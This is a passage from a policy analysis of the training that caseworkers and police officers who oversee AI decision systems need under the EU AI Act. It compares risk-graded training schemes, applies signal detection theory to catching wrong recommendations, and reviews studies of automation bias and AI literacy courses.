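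This objection is strong where a cheap change to the screen would remove a common error. An office should ask for that change before it trains forty people to work around the problem. But an office that buys its software may have to wait for the provider to act, and new warnings help only if caseworkers know how to respond to them. Design changes are also hard to aim at undiscovered faults. Better design therefore reduces how much training is proportionate, but Article 26(2) still requires a competent overseer.

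Role-specific training does not have to take more staff time overall. If an office has 100 employees, ten of them caseworkers, and everyone takes the one-hour course, halving the course for the other 90 would save 45 hours. That is enough to give each caseworker four and a half hours of role-specific training. Someone would still have to prepare practice files and keep them up to date. For a small office this could cost more than the staff time, unless the provider supplies the files or several offices share them.

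### Schemes that grade training by risk

Canada, the United States and the think tank interface have each tried to link training to risk. Canada's scheme has the most levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* bases federal departments' training duties on the level that the questionnaire assigns to a system. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, so it would cover a Canadian version of the caseworker's system.

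The table compares the training rules before Canada amended the directive in June 2025 with those in a consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

| Level | Likely effects of the decision | Training before June 2025 | Draft of November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | Role-based, on using and explaining the system at a high level |
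| II | Moderate, short-term and likely reversible | Documentation on the system | The same as Level I |
| III | High, ongoing and difficult to reverse | Documentation and completed courses | Role-based, with technical content, and recurring |
| IV | Very high, perpetual and irreversible | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion | The same as Level III |

In the older version, the training a department had to provide depended heavily on the system's rating. A department whose benefits system was rated Level II could meet the training rule by giving staff documentation, which the European Commission considers insufficient for people who oversee high-risk systems. The questionnaire's instructions are to choose the lowest-scoring option when the answer is unknown, so a department that knows little about its system is more likely to get a low rating. Even at Level IV, departments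 only had to verify that staff had completed the training, not that they could find an error.

The draft would have made training role-based at every level, which would have been a clear improvement for overseers. But it dropped the requirement to verify that people completed the training and did not replace it with a check of their competence.

The adopted amendment may differ from both versions. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates the amendment to 24 June 2025 and lists improvements to transparency, accountability and testing, but does not mention training. The Secretariat's May 2026 page on the questionnaire cites section numbers that do not match the draft. Departments therefore have to take their current duties from the amended directive. The table is mainly useful for comparing two ways to grade training.

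The United States uses one threshold instead of four levels. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a single category of "high-impact AI". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, defined the category in its April 2025 memorandum to federal agencies, M-25-21, as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used this way to decide on federal benefits is high-impact. A system stays in the category even if a person reviews the decision.

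For these systems, agencies must ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" for the people who operate them. The training should be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it. For the rest of the workforce, the memorandum calls only for foundational knowledge of how to use AI responsibly. The benefits office's one-hour course would suit the rest of the workforce but would not meet the rule for operators, because it is given only once and barely covers the eligibility system. Its ten questions are a form of assessment, but they do not show whether a caseworker can interpret a recommendation. The memorandum sets no pass mark and lets each agency decide how often to repeat the training.

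OMB's rules also show how a government can limit exceptions based on burden. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement only after finding in writing that the requirement would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary with its reasons. The cost of training is not a separate ground for a waiver. Pilot projects of limited scale and duration are exempt, although agencies must follow the rules where practicable. This exemption is harder to defend for decisions about benefits, because wrongly refusing someone during a pilot can do as much harm as refusing them afterwards.

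Velasco and colleagues propose three tiers based on how a person works with AI, not on job title, seniority or technical background. The tiers are cumulative, so an overseer also needs the knowledge in the lower tiers. For people whose jobs require a particular AI system, the organisation should keep records of system-specific training and a written explanation of how that training fits their roles and risks. Someone who occasionally uses a chatbot stays in the baseline tier but moves up when the chatbot becomes integral to the job.

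This scheme is probably the easiest for an employer to use, because they can start with a list of AI systems and the people who work with them. Its weakness is that the top tier follows the Act's high-risk category without dividing it further. A caseworker and an officer who identifies suspects by their faces would be in the same tier, though they could need quite different amounts of training. An office could use the tiers to choose the type of training, and factors such as severity and visibility to decide how much.

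### Three roles compared

The table applies those factors to a clerk who drafts letters with a chatbot, the benefits caseworker, and a police officer who confirms a match after a system searches a database for a face from a camera.

| Factor | Clerk | Caseworker | Police officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | Usually minor, but a wrong appeal deadline can cost someone a benefit | Lost income or debt, and an appeal may come too late | Wrongful arrest, which a later release cannot undo |
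| Autonomy of the system | Drafts text that the clerk sends | Recommends a decision that the caseworker takes | Proposes a match that the officer confirms |
| People at risk | The recipient of each letter | One household per file, but many if a fault recurs | One person per match, but many if the system scans crowds |
| Visibility of errors | High, if the clerk knows the case | Mixed, since some errors appear only in attachments | Low, since a wrong match can closely resemble the right person |
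| Other safeguards | The clerk can check against the file | Appeals and referral to the team leader | A second person's check, with exceptions |
| Existing knowledge | The office's letters and procedures | Benefits law, but not necessarily the system | Police procedure, but not necessarily comparing faces |

A general course plus a short lesson on checking letters is probably proportionate for the clerk. The lesson should cover the details that matter most to recipients, such as deadlines, sums and the reasons for a decision. A practical test would add little if the clerk can compare every draft with the file. This would change if the office used the chatbot to judge whether an applicant qualifies, which is a high-risk use.

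The caseworker needs training on the eligibility system itself, and the office needs some evidence that she can find its errors. Those errors can cause serious harm, and some are visible only to someone who knows where to look. Her knowledge of benefits law can make her training considerably shorter than that of a newcomer to benefits work.

The police officer's role justifies the most demanding training of the three. A wrong match can lead to an arrest within minutes, and the error is hard to see because the system selects faces for their similarity. Years of police work may not make someone good at comparing photographs of strangers. The officer should therefore practise on pairs of similar faces, using images as poor as those from the actual cameras, and show adequate skill before confirming matches that lead to action.

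Article 14(5) of the Act bars a deployer from acting on an identification from such a system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each person misses one wrong match in five and their mistakes are independent, both will miss one in 25. They are likely to miss more than that, because both are comparing the same two similar faces.

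The requirement for a second check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A police officer may then work without one. This exemption reduces the burden on the police force by removing a safeguard, so the officer needs to be better at the task than either officer would if there were two.

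## What an overseer must be able to do

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires overseers to be competent but does not describe the skills they need. Article 14(4) comes closest, listing five things that a provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate": understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, decide not to use the system or to override it, and interrupt it. The list is part of the provider's duties, but a benefits office can reasonably treat it as a job description, because a system that lets people detect anomalies is of little use if the office's caseworkers cannot detect them.

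### From knowing to doing

The phrase "properly understand" in Article 14(4) could mean being able to repeat a sentence from the manual or being able to catch a mistake on a busy afternoon. Medical schools have a similar problem, because a student who passes a written exam may still be unable to examine a patient. In 1990 George Miller, an American medical educator, proposed four levels for assessing clinical competence: knows, knows how, shows how and does. For example, a student may know what a heart murmur is, know how to listen for one, and show an examiner that she can hear it, but still not do it on the ward with six patients waiting.

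The table applies Miller's levels to the caseworker.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | Knows | Knows how | Shows how | Does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand limits and detect anomalies | The system can add another person's wages to a file | Explains which details to compare | Finds the wrong wages in a practice file | Finds them in her daily files |
| Remain aware of automation bias | People tend to rely too much on automated output | Explains why she should read the attachments before the recommendation | Finds the disabled brother in the letter, though the system flagged nothing | Still reads attachments after months of correct recommendations |
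| Interpret the output | A high confidence score is not proof | Explains what the score covers | Judges a practice file correctly when the score is high but a fact is missing | Does the same with real applicants |
| Disregard or override | She may reject a recommendation | Explains what evidence would justify it | Rejects wrong recommendations, confirms correct ones and gives reasons | Does so when it means more work |
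| Interrupt the system | The head of the office can switch it off | Explains which errors she should report, and to whom | Reports a repeated error in an exercise, with examples | Reports a real one promptly |

An office can check the first two levels by asking questions. It has to watch the caseworker handle a file to check the third, and it needs evidence from her ordinary work to check the fourth. Competence, meaning demonstrated ability, begins at the third level. The one-hour course and its ten multiple-choice questions cover only the first level, and only for general facts about AI.

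A caseworker can also spot a wage error in a practice file but miss one at her desk, where she has four minutes per application. More training may not help in that case.

The provider has to supply much of the knowledge for the first row. Under Article 13(3), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the instructions for use must state the system's expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A caseworker who reads that the system is 97% accurate can act on that figure only if she also learns where errors occur, for instance that wage records are less reliable for people who share a name and date of birth.

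Article 14(4) is least demanding about automation bias, since it refers only to remaining aware of the tendency. Read literally, that is Miller's lowest level, and a slide about the dangers of over-reliance might satisfy it. Langer and colleagues, in their paper on testing for compliance, give a similar checklist item, that the overseer "has been made aware" of the tendency to overtrust AI. They contrast such checklists with studies of whether overseers detect errors. The rest of Article 14 supports a more demanding reading. Its first paragraph requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and its second says that oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks. The EDPS similarly reserves the word "effective" for oversight with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A caseworker who can define automation bias but still approves a wrong refusal has not had that impact.

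The system's output is easy to misinterpret because a confidence score of 95% can mean different things. It may mean that 95 out of 100 similar recommendations were correct in testing, or it may be a ranking that is a poor guide to how often the system is right. The caseworker needs to know which. She also has to remember that the score reflects only the data the system received. In the case of the disabled brother, the system could give the single person's rate a confidence score of 99% and still be wrong.

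Article 14(4) distinguishes overriding an output from deciding not to use the system in a particular situation. If an applicant's payslips come from a country whose records the system cannot read, the caseworker may do better to work through the file by hand. She has to recognise such files before she sees the recommendation, because the suggested sum may influence her.

The caseworker and the head of the office share the fifth ability. The caseworker reports recurring errors, and the head of the office has to know how to halt the system safely and what happens to the applications in the queue. The words "as appropriate" probably allow this division, but the office should train each person for their part.

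### Oversight as signal detection

For any single file, most of these abilities lead to one choice, whether to accept the recommendation or object to it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing this choice with signal detection theory. Researchers originally developed the theory to study how people detect faint physical signals, such as a quiet tone. In a hearing test, someone who presses the button at the slightest suspicion will catch more tones but also press it more often during silence. Counting only the tones they caught would make their hearing seem better than it is.

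For an overseer, the signal is a wrong recommendation. The theory uses the detection rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations the overseer catches, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct recommendations the overseer objects to. Both rates depend on sensitivity and response bias, which Langer and colleagues distinguish. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Response bias is how readily a person reports an error given a certain amount of evidence, and can be thought of as a threshold for objecting.

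The theory assumes that every file gives the caseworker a stronger or weaker impression that the recommendation is wrong. A missing payslip strengthens this impression, and a matching employer's letter weakens it. Wrong recommendations produce stronger impressions on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The caseworker objects whenever the impression exceeds her threshold. If she lowers this threshold, she catches more errors but also objects to more correct recommendations. She can improve one rate without worsening the other only if correct and wrong recommendations become easier to tell apart.

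The usual measure of sensitivity is called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(60%) is about 0.25 and *z*(10%) is about −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the person objects to correct and wrong recommendations equally often, and so cannot tell them apart. Larger values mean the two groups of impressions lie further apart.

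The threshold has its own measure, *c*, which is minus half the sum of the same two *z* values. It is 0 when the threshold lies midway between the two groups and rises as the person demands more evidence before objecting.

### What a warning can change

In an invented example, the caseworker reviews 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong. She flags 30 of the wrong ones and 95 of the 950 correct ones. The office then sends staff a message saying that AI makes mistakes and they should be careful. In the next 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are again wrong, she flags 38 of the wrong ones and 193 of the correct ones.

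| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 30 of 50 = 60% | 38 of 50 = 76% |
| False-alarm rate | 95 of 950 = 10% | 193 of 950 ≈ 20% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.5 | 0.71 − (−0.83) ≈ 1.5 |
| Threshold *c* | about 0.51 | about 0.06 |
| Share of her objections that are justified | 30 of 125 = 24% | 38 of 231 ≈ 16% |

After the warning, the caseworker is no better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones. She objects more often to both, and a smaller share of her objections is justified. An office that looked only at the detection rate would wrongly conclude that the warning had worked.

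The warning may still have been worthwhile. It led her to catch eight more errors, but also to object to 98 more correct recommendations, or about twelve for each extra error caught. If an objection means asking the applicant for one more document, the office might accept twelve unnecessary requests to prevent one wrongful refusal. If it means reversing the recommendation, twelve is far too many, because the caseworker would be making about twelve new mistakes for each one she corrected. An office should therefore decide what happens after an objection before it asks its staff to be more suspicious.

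Training that raised her sensitivity would avoid most of this trade-off. With a d′ of 2.0 and the original false-alarm rate of 10%, she would catch about 38 errors, as many as after the warning, but flag only 95 correct recommendations.

The share of files she handles correctly would be a poor guide here. It falls from 88.5% before the warning to 79.5% afterwards, but she would score 95% if she approved everything without reading it, and she would catch no errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that participants who used different designs of AI support had similar overall accuracy, but a design built around recommendations led them to require less evidence. A change in the screen can therefore move a caseworker's threshold even if her training and accuracy stay the same.

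*Keeping an Eye on AI*, which also treats monitoring as signal detection, helps to explain why a general warning such as "AI makes mistakes" might leave sensitivity unchanged. To monitor successfully, overseers must have the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. Training can direct their attention to the right details, and clear standards and feedback on past outcomes can improve their interpretation. A general warning gives them neither a detail to look for nor any feedback. The caseworker could instead practice comparing the employer named in a wage record with the one in the application, and receive a monthly list of her decisions that were overturned on appeal.

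Some overseers do have a threshold problem, however. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two problems when they discuss how to help people detect discrimination. Training in recognising the evidence suits people with low sensitivity, while people with a badly placed threshold may need more accurate beliefs about how common discrimination is. A caseworker who reads files well but believes that the system never fails might object only when the evidence is overwhelming. Telling her that one recommendation in twenty is wrong could help her more than a day of practice. A general course could help her a little, but knowing her own system's error rate would help more.

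The formula for d′ assumes that impressions of correct and wrong recommendations follow normal curves of equal width, which may not be true of benefits files. The result also depends on which errors are in the sample. A caseworker could have a high d′ for mismatched wages and a d′ near 0 for facts in attached letters, and a single overall figure would not show the difference.

### Two measures of reliance

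Many recent experiments measure something slightly different, which is how people change their minds when they see a system's advice. Participants first answer a question alone, then see the advice and give a final answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use two measures of this kind, which they take from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

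- *Relative AI reliance* concerns the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the system was right. It is the share of these cases in which the person adopts the system's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* concerns the cases in which the person was right at first and the system was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person keeps their own answer.

Suppose the caseworker decides 200 practice files before seeing the system's recommendations. In 40 of them, she is wrong and the system is right. She switches to the system's answer in 30 of those, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. In another 10, she is right and the system is wrong. She keeps her answer in 6 of those, so her relative self-reliance is 60%. The remaining 150 files do not count, because following the system could not have changed whether she was right.

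Good oversight requires high scores on both measures, because someone who always follows the system scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while someone who always ignores it gets the opposite result. The 46 physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues scored about 64% on each.

These measures are closely related to signal detection, but the terms can be confusing. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls accepting correct advice a "hit" and accepting wrong advice a "false alarm", and counts only cases where the person and the system disagreed at first. For an overseer, a false alarm is instead an objection to a correct output. When there are only two possible answers, such as grant and refuse, exactly one side of a disagreement is right, so the paper's hit rate equals relative AI reliance and its false-alarm rate equals 100% minus relative self-reliance.

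For a benefits office, the reliance measures have two drawbacks. They require the caseworker's own answer before she sees the recommendation, but her normal screen shows the recommendation from the start. They also leave out files in which she and the system make the same mistake. If she would have overlooked the letter about the disabled brother anyway, her failure to correct the system does not lower either score, but the applicant still receives too little. The detection rate includes that file, so it better measures whether applicants are protected.

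### Unfair treatment that no single file reveals

Signal detection works well for mismatched wages because the recommendation is clearly wrong and the evidence is in the file, but neither is true of some unfair treatment.

In a hypothetical case, the office refuses unemployment benefit to people who resigned without a good reason, and what counts as a good reason is often a matter of judgement. In one year the system makes recommendations on 400 applications from people who resigned. It recommends refusal for 40 of the 100 applicants born abroad (40%) and 60 of the other 300 (20%). It explains each recommended refusal with a reason that the office's rules allow.

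Ten caseworkers share these files equally. Each sees about ten applicants who were born abroad, and the system recommends refusing about four of them. At the rate for everyone else, it would recommend refusing two. A caseworker can hardly notice this difference, because even if the true rate were 20% for both groups, about one caseworker in eight would see four or more recommended refusals by chance. The office's analyst has all 400 results, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large across so many. *Keeping an Eye on AI* therefore treats group fairness as something to monitor in aggregate data over days or weeks.

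Experiments by Jakob and colleagues give some reason to doubt that an attentive caseworker would notice the pattern after enough files. The researchers taught online participants a clear standard: an employee deserved a pay rise if the average of three performance scores was above 3.5. Participants then reviewed 256 decisions, each with a name, a portrait and the scores, and flagged those they suspected of bias. In the main version, the company refused a rise to half of the deserving women and gave one to half of the undeserving men. Participants were more likely to flag a refusal when the employee was a woman, and a rise when the employee was a man.

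In another version, the company assigned employees to one of two equally attractive departments. The link between gender and wrong decisions was just as strong, but it matched no familiar stereotype. The pattern had no significant effect on participants' readiness to flag a decision, and they were much worse at describing it afterwards. The researchers conclude that familiar ideas about discrimination direct people's attention to certain patterns. A caseworker who expects bias against people born abroad might therefore notice it, but miss an equally large bias against people from a particular district.

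These participants were not professional reviewers, and they spent less than an hour on the task. But their task was easier than the caseworker's in important ways. They had an exact standard that every biased decision broke, and they saw all the cases themselves. The caseworker has no formula for deciding whether a reason to resign is good, and her colleagues have most of the files she would need for comparison.

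People also disagree about what the right result would be. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, distinguish individual fairness, under which people with the same attributes receive similar predictions, from group fairness, under which groups receive similar outcomes in proportion to their size. Suppose applicants born abroad more often lack a letter from their former employer confirming why they left. If the system treats everyone without a letter alike, it may satisfy individual fairness and still refuse applicants born abroad twice as often as others. To make the refusal rates equal, the office might have to accept other evidence from people who cannot get a letter, and reasonable people can defend either policy.

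Corrêa and colleagues count only five mentions of fairness in the AI Act and no definition in its binding part. They argue that overseers should nevertheless look for discrimination, since human oversight is meant to reduce risks to fundamental rights. Langer, Baum and Schlicker conclude that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before signal detection can apply. Choosing one is difficult because the various definitions cannot all be met at once, as Langer and colleagues note in their later paper on compliance.

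The choice of standard determines what counts as an error. If the office requires the same result for the same documents, all 40 refusals may be correct. If it requires equal refusal rates, about 20 are too many, but nobody can say which 20. The caseworker then has no detection rate for this kind of unfairness, because no individual file can be identified as the error. The analyst can have a detection rate if the office treats each quarterly report as a case and decides in advance how large a gap requires investigation. Managers and lawyers should make that decision, within the limits of anti-discrimination law, so that a caseworker does not have to settle it alone while reviewing a file.

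Even the analyst needs training in reading such figures. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that people's judgements depend on whether they see who was accepted or who was rejected, regardless of whether the decision-maker discriminated. People tend to expect equal numbers from each group in whichever list they see, and overlook what it implies about the other list. In the office's example, the refused applicants are 40 people born abroad and 60 others, which might look harmless or even favourable to the first group. The successful applicants are 60 people born abroad and 240 others, which looks much worse. Both lists describe the same 400 decisions, so the analyst should compare the two groups' refusal rates.

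Software can provide some of this information for individual files. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor that alerts overseers to possibly unfair outputs so they know which to check. The alert would give the caseworker evidence she could not have found herself. The monitor would also apply its designers' chosen idea of fairness, and Langer and colleagues question whether a tool that detects only one type of unfairness counts as a success.

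The caseworker can still contribute by recording her reasons in a consistent form, so that the analyst can compare her decisions with her colleagues', and by reporting suspicions that she cannot prove from her own files. She should also know about any group for which the system performs worse. When appropriate, the provider's instructions must describe how it performs for specific groups.

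## Whether general AI training improves oversight

The case against a one-off general course depends on whether learning about AI in general helps people catch its mistakes. Testing this requires comparing people who took such training with similar people who did not, and few researchers have done so. Far more experiments measure how often wrong AI advice misleads people, which shows the size of the problem but not whether training solves it.

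### How often wrong advice misleads people

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that the EDPS cites. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

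The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice. The AI product did not exist, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, and 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. Still, every radiologist could see the image and could have rated it without help. A caseworker who sees a recommendation to refuse an application can likewise check it against the applicant's last payslip when that is in the file.

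People may defer to any advice that looks authoritative, whether or not it comes from AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people but labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice made the clinicians significantly less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI-generated. If people defer to authoritative advice in general, teaching them how AI works may not address the main cause.

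The evidence that a system displays can also mislead people. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions before and after seeing an AI system's answer, and judged whether the sources it cited supported that answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the system helped them overall. But its effect depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one source supported its answer:

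| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the system | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, system right | Adopted the right answer in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%) | Adopted it in 17 of 50 cases (34%) |
| Physician right at first, system wrong | Kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) | Kept it in 23 of 25 cases (92%) |

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't choose at random which answers would seem well supported, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. The gap is still a good reason to doubt the usual advice to check an AI system's sources. In the warehouse worker's file, the wage record does show an income above the limit, but the wages belong to someone else. A caseworker who checks only whether the record supports the refusal will confirm it.

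Explaining the system's reasoning does not necessarily help either. In a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

### The claim that no evidence exists

Velasco and colleagues claim that nobody has yet published evidence of a corporate or public programme in AI literacy that achieves what the AI Act asks for in Article 4. They suggest three reasons: employers design most training to raise productivity, companies that sell courses have no quality standard to meet, and researchers lack well-tested ways to measure AI literacy in working adults.

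The claim is plausible, but its truth depends on which version of Article 4 it refers to. The old version, which the brief's summary still describes as the duty, left its standard undefined, so nobody could show that a course met it. For the new version, a short quiz before and after a course could provide some evidence. The brief describes no systematic search for evaluations of training, and the review it cites is about instruments for measuring literacy, so a few useful evaluations could exist that the brief does not cover.

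For overseers, getting better at finding errors matters more than whether a programme satisfies Article 4. Convincing evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned caseworkers to the general course, role-specific training of the same length, or a waiting list. All would then review the same files, some with wrong recommendations, and the researchers would compare the groups' detection and false-alarm rates. The trial would need the waiting list because people often do better the second time they take a test, even if they have learned nothing in between. The two courses would need to be the same length so that extra hours could not explain a better result.

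Such a trial needs more people than most offices have. Suppose that caseworkers without training catch 50% of wrong recommendations and that training raises this to 70%. Researchers would need about 90 independent judgements of wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. If each caseworker judged ten, each group would need more than nine caseworkers. One person's judgements are not independent, since someone who misses one wage error is likely to miss the next. Several offices that use the same eligibility system could run the trial together, perhaps with the provider's help.

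Weaker evidence is easier to get but also easier to misread. If staff say a course was useful, that shows they liked it, but not that their oversight improved. Even if they catch more errors afterwards, this may be only because they object more readily.

General courses may work despite the lack of good trials. Role-specific training also lacks good trials, and no trial seems to have tested it on people who review benefits decisions. An office that demands proof before replacing its one-hour course has no proof that the existing course works either. Until better evidence is available, it has to choose between types of training based on experiments with other people and other tasks.

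### Lectures and reading about AI

The most direct test of general instruction is *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned high-school seniors to a control group or to a group that received a text explaining how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and the text did not reduce this over-reliance.

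This experiment has the right design, because the two groups differed only in whether they received the text. The text's content also resembles that of the office's one-hour course. But the participants were teenagers with no professional knowledge of the task, and a short text is weaker instruction than a course with a teacher. The result casts doubt on whether general information is enough, though a longer course for professionals might do better.

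*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a much longer course. Their 20 hours of AI literacy training covered the capabilities of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

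Assessors scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received some flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The second group also named the right diagnosis as their first choice less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

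The harm in the affected cases was probably larger than these averages suggest, because only half of the recommendations in the second group contained errors. If the other half did no damage, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that had them. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the physicians may never have seen the bad advice.

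The trial compared the effects of good and bad advice, and every participant had taken the 20-hour course, so it cannot show whether the training helped. Physicians without the course might have done just as badly, or much worse. The trial does show that people can complete a long general course, including lessons on critical evaluation, and still follow wrong advice often enough to harm patients. Completing the course is therefore poor evidence that a particular physician can oversee the system. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial with 60 participants, cannot show whether training helps either, since all of its physicians had also received AI training.

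People can still be unable to tell when AI is helping them after a lecture on it. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year medical students an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a patient, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the students whose accuracy stayed the same did. The students seem to have noticed that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was an improvement. Hayden and colleagues report no comparison with students who missed the lecture, so their results do not show what effect it had.

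Research on automation outside AI leads to an even more pessimistic view. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes that automation bias occurs in beginners and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough, arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and the review concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. A measure can make an error much rarer without preventing it altogether, so the conclusion about training does not necessarily make courses for overseers pointless. For the benefits office, a fall from 150 missed errors a year to 90 would be well worth having.

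Telling people how accurate an AI system is can also mislead them. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) points out that users' data often differs from the data developers used to measure accuracy, which makes the stated figure a poor guide to how far users can trust the system.

Information about the specific case seems to work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians, all with AI training, evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light showing how likely the recommendation was to be right. These ratings averaged the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (confidence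 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This result supports the objection that money may be better spent on system design than on training. Both groups had AI training, so the improvement was in addition to any effect of the training. But the physicians saw the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which helped. A traffic light also fails when the other models make the same mistake as the first. In the file with the disabled brother, three more systems that read only the form would all approve the single person's rate, so the light would be green.

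### Practice on system failures

There is better evidence for letting people experience a system's failures than for telling them about failures. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared the two. They recruited 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could also check the tank levels and gas flows themselves.

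In a four-hour first session, the students practised finding and repairing faults by hand. In a second session they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid then worked perfectly throughout the training. For the other half, it gave no alarm for two of the ten faults. These students recorded every fault they found, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute block how well they had done.

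A 100-minute test with 14 faults followed. The aid handled the first nine correctly, gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and misidentified the last.

| Error in the test | Students who were only warned | Students who had also experienced missing alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
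| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

All the students had heard the same warning, but most of those who had only been warned still missed the first silent fault. The students who had experienced missing alarms also checked the system more often while everything seemed normal, requesting information about 19 times a minute compared with 14. The gap between the groups had almost disappeared by the second silent fault. The researchers see this as further evidence for the effect of experience, because by then the students who had only been warned had also experienced a failure.

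The experience did not make the students better at checking diagnoses. They were just as likely as the others to accept the wrong diagnosis at the end, and after an alarm both groups checked only about 60% of the readings needed to confirm the aid's diagnosis. By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which the paper also describes, students who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only received a warning, but they did not check more often when there was no alarm. People apparently learn to distrust the function that failed but still trust the rest of the system.

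This finding applies to the caseworker's two files. Practice on wrong refusals, such as the one with another woman's wages, should make her check the system's recommendations and the records behind them. It may not make her read an attached letter when the system has flagged no problem. An office that wants her to catch both kinds of error probably has to include both in her practice, and a new kind of failure may need its own practice files. A general course can hardly provide such practice, because the people who write it do not know how the eligibility system fails.

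The experiment also suggests that a demonstration without errors can be a poor introduction to a system. The warned students had practised with an aid that never failed, which may have raised their trust in it. Part of the difference between the groups could therefore reflect the harm of flawless practice rather than the benefit of experiencing failures. Providers tend to demonstrate their software on files that it handles well. If the office trains its caseworkers the same way and adds a warning slide, it nearly repeats the less successful condition.

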